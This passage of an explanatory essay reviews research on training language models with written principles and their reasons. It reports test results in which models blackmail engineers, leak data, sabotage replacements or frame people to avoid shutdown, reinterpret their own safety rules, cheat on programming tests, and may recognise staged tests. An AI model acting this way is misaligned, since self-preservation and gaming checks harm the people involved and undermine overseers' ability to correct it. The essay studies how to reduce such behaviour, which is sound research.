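Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. A model handles a company's email, including messages that show the company may replace it. It can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. Each fine-tuning example, by contrast, was a single question and answer, with no email to manage and no threat to the model.

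The researchers wrote a Spec for this purpose that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why someone with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. It also uses Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage the model to be calm about being replaced.

They compared their method with a baseline from deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024. Deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason about a written policy before it answers. The baseline used only that method's fine-tuning stage, which trains the model on responses that include this reasoning. The table shows how often two models with 32 billion weights did something harmful in the test.

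| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 68% | 54% |
| Reasoned responses (the baseline) | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the Spec, then reasoned responses | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues ran the released models through the test themselves and got similar results, with 3 and 11 percent in the last row.

The table shows what a model gains from reading documents about principles before it sees examples of applying them. It doesn't compare reasons with no reasons, because the baseline contains reasons too. The documents also added millions of training tokens, but training on the documents alone fell far short of the combined result, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. Models that read the documents and then trained on answers without written reasoning also did better than the baseline.

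The advantage depends on how many examples are available. Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many conversations for a comparable result, and Qwen3 needed a tenth as many if the conversations included reasoning. But with plenty of conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did almost nothing harmful whether or not it had been trained on the documents. Enough of these conversations may make the documents unnecessary, or the test may be too easy to show a remaining difference.

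### Reasons compared with more rules

To isolate the effect of reasons, Li and colleagues wrote three Specs around the same five rules. The first stated the rules and what they require. The second added the values and motives behind each rule. The third split each rule into many subrules and was about as long as the one with reasons. The models trained on equal amounts of text for each Spec.

Both longer Specs reduced harmful acts compared with the plain rules. The reasons had a clearer advantage over subrules in reducing policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. For example, a model might read a rule about protecting the company as permission to sabotage its own replacement.

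| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

The medical students who used MYCIN's rules needed to know what a rule was for so they could see when they might break it. Here, the same kind of explanation instead left the models less room to invent exceptions.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, also gave models the same five rules with different justifications, but found no such benefit. One version gave no reasons, another told the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigns them, and the third derived four of the rules from the fifth, which was to favour American interests. Models given the three versions behaved much the same, both before and after further training that rewarded breaking the rules.

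This evidence comes from only one model with 20 billion weights and one run for each version. The reason may also have been poor, because a model that avoids harm for the sake of national advantage has no obvious grounds to avoid it when doing so doesn't serve that advantage. These models also had extensive practice at following the rules, including reinforcement learning, which may have left little for reasons to add. Li and colleagues' results also suggest that reasons add little when examples are plentiful.

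### Right actions and voiced reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Earlier tests had shown that Claude would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers tried to correct this in Claude Sonnet 4 and measured the results with three invented scenarios where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

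The researchers first generated tens of thousands of situations like those in the test and selected about 10,000 responses in which the assistant did nothing wrong. Training on these had surprisingly little effect. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the prompt, which told the assistant to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about its uncertainty, and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted this instruction before training. The assistant behaved properly in both sets of responses, but in the new set it wrote more about its ethical obligations.

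| Training examples | Tokens | Harmful acts |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Right action, in situations like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Right action with fuller ethical reasoning, in situations like the test | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with fuller ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The result for advice, in the last row, is the most striking because those conversations look least like the test. In one, a security engineer for a power grid says that attackers are exploiting the time it takes to get human approval for large defensive measures. The engineer asks how far to raise the limit on what software may do alone. Claude declines to name a number, saying that people who know the grid should decide. It suggests finding out why an automatic response once cut off 47,000 customers, and allowing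 quick automatic action only where it is easy to reverse. Claude faces no temptation here, but it has to explain why speed might not justify removing human oversight.

On an automated assessment that went beyond the three scenarios, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misbehaviour, ahead of models trained on either set that resembled the test. Good behaviour learned from situations that resemble a test may not carry over to new ones. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later Claude models did.

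Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's counterpart to a Model Spec, together with stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large collection of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the texts weren't about blackmail. In separate runs on a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The researchers don't know which features of the stories matter, and they say any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked.

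### What changed along with the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that a model must learn why good behaviour makes sense. Their results are consistent with this, but the responses that worked best differed from the others in other ways besides the reasons they gave.

Even the responses with less reasoning included some. In one published example, an assistant that inspects ships could sabotage a rival system but refuses, adding that sabotage would compromise its integrity. The successful responses had longer and better-developed reasoning, so the comparison is between more and less explanation.

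The instruction used to produce these examples also specified values, including honesty, openness and deference to human decisions. That probably affected what the assistant did as well as what it said. In the example from this set, the assistant plans to document an unfair evaluation and raise it through the proper channels, which gives the model something constructive to copy. The number of examples doesn't explain the difference, since the researchers got similar results when they cut every set to 8,000 examples.

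The same problem is clearer in the advice conversations, where Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution more closely. A model trained on the drafts acted harmfully in 19 percent of cases, compared with about 1 percent for a model trained on the rewritten responses. Claude wrote the drafts with the constitution's guidance in its prompt, so they presumably gave reasons too, yet training on them barely improved on the original model's 22 percent. Rewriting may have improved the reasons, but it may equally have removed bad advice or made the tone more consistent.

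A cleaner test would keep the actions the same and change only the reasons. Researchers could delete the reasons from the rewritten responses, or replace them with equally well-written reasons from other conversations, as Dhaini and colleagues did with explanations in prompts. If the swapped reasons worked nearly as well, the benefit would come from the style of careful deliberation rather than from understanding why a particular act is wrong.

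People wrote very little of this training text. They stated the principles, and language models turned these into millions of tokens of documents, dilemmas and answers. The results therefore show that a model can learn from principles that people explain once and other models apply to cases. They provide little evidence about the value of having an expert explain each decision. The Google DeepMind team, which worked in a similar way, advises developers to save their best model for criticising and rewriting. The principles document that worked best for that team also included guidance on how to weigh traits against each other and when not to follow one, though the team didn't test how much this contributed.

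### How robust the effect is

Anthropic employed or funded the researchers behind both main positive results, so work by other groups is especially useful. Google DeepMind adapted the methods to Gemini 3 Flash and tested it on four kinds of situation unlike those in its training. In one, the model played a therapist whose client pressed it to confirm delusions. Fine-tuning on conversations that showed the desired traits helped in all four. Training on documents helped in most, but only after weeks of failed attempts, and early versions could list the traits but didn't reliably act on them.

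*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a largely negative result. Researchers trained one copy of a model on 340 million tokens about fictional AIs that choose to behave well, including why they reject the alternative, and another copy on text about AIs that choose to behave badly. After both copies had learned to reason about mathematics and programming, they performed about the same on realistic tests of agents as each other and as a copy that had read neither set. The training documents described scenarios rather than explaining a Spec, and the models had no safety training afterwards. The result shows that reading about good conduct isn't enough, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that documents need suitable examples to go with them.

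Baines and colleagues looked for where the method stops working. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading ships. They trained some models on documents about clerks who followed a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about clerks who sought the highest profit. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments that fit both motives. When the motives later conflicted, models trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and models trained on the profit documents chose profit 92 percent of the time.

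The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2 percent, with ones that only the opposite motive could explain. Models that had read about the charter now followed it 13 percent of the time. They still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking them about it wouldn't have revealed the change.

This sensitivity is less surprising if we treat learning as inference. After the replacement, the profit motive fit all 8,192 assignments and the charter fit only 8,028, so a learner that treated every example as correct should switch to the profit motive. But real training data contain mistakes, and a developer would want a well-explained principle to outweigh a few of them. In the email test, training on the documents gave some protection against bad examples. When 2 percent of the fine-tuning responses went against the Spec, Qwen2.5 did something harmful in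 31 percent of cases if it had been trained on the documents and in 65 percent if it hadn't. With 20 percent bad responses, the model trained on the documents was as harmful as one with no added training.

Some of the charter's rules appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning. Training on the documents raised the rate at which one model followed these rules from 19 to 53 percent, and another model's rate from 26 to 37 percent. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced worked cases of these rules in the documents with general descriptions. Part of what looks like learning from principles may therefore be learning from examples in the text. But the documents were a weak test of teaching reasons, because they mostly presented the charter as something to apply exactly and did little to argue for it.

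Teaching a model reasons seems to work less well when they go against something it has already learned. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, built on the finding that models that learn to cheat on programming tests can begin to misbehave in other ways. They trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. The model adopted this view and defended it when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more widely than models not trained on the documents.

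The same idea did work when it was in the prompt during reinforcement learning. The model still learned to cheat, but its other behaviour didn't get worse. Documents also worked when they linked cheating with ethical views that the model didn't already associate with it. This may be why the cheese experiment succeeded, since a pretrained model has few strong associations between liking cream cheese and anything else.

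### Staged tests

All these tests are staged, and a model might behave well because it recognises them. OpenAI's researchers say of their own experiment that documents about AI safety could make a model better at noticing a test without making it behave better elsewhere, and they recommend that future studies measure this. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published its blackmail scenario, so the models couldn't have read about it, but they could still have noticed that it was contrived.

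Some evidence suggests that models respond to the scenario as a story. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 did more harm when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model then falls back on its training data about fictional AIs, many of which behave badly. If so, some of their training may have worked by changing the model's predictions of how such stories go.

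A model can also score low on a misbehaviour test because it has become less capable. Google DeepMind's early training conversations never used software tools, and some of the resulting models became worse at using them. A model that can't send email won't leak data that way, and it may even invent an acceptable-sounding reason for not trying. The team reduced the problem by mixing in ordinary training conversations.

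The order of training may also matter. In a forum discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one reader argued that a model should learn its principles before it has any idea of itself as an assistant. Otherwise, it might treat the documents as describing a role it has to play. The cheese models met this condition, but the models in the email test had already been trained as assistants. Li and her co-authors chose them to see whether the method would help models that people use.

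### Explained judgement or explicit rules

Developers disagree about how much a written set of principles should explain. Li and colleagues contrast Anthropic's constitution, which relies on values and judgement, with OpenAI's Model Spec, which puts more weight on clear rules. The argument for explanation is that a model that has learned the reason for a rule can apply that reason in cases the rule doesn't cover. Others favour rules because a longer list covers more situations, and a value may be too vague to prevent harm in an unfamiliar one. Their own comparison gives some support to both sides, since subrules and reasons each helped.

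*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recounts an earlier Anthropic experiment that found a similar trade-off. Kundu and colleagues compared models trained on a single principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity, with models trained on detailed lists of principles. The single principle worked well, but the lists gave developers more control over particular behaviours. A model has to work out what "good for humanity" means from its pretraining, and the developer may not find out how the model has interpreted the phrase until people are using the model.

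OpenAI also has an argument for rules that doesn't depend on how well models generalise. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. Models should instead follow a chain of command, made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would dislike the result. If models obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone. This objection would remain even if there were better evidence that reasons generalise, because a model can reliably apply a value that many of its users reject.

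OpenAI moved some way towards explanation in October 2026, when *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised its guidance around underlying values such as harm minimization and faithfulness to human intent. The company's reason is that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The revision keeps a chain of command but drops much of the detailed advice on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that its models don't yet fully follow the new version and said it was looking for training methods to help them absorb the principles, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

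The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the new Spec differs little from the old one in philosophy or practice. His main criticism, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), is that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't show what to do in hard cases. The cheese conversations have the same problem. If honesty, care and the user's wishes all support the same reply, the example can't teach a model which of them should take priority. An example in which they conflict would be more useful. For instance, someone about to invest their savings might ask only for encouragement, and the example would explain why the assistant should mention the risk anyway.
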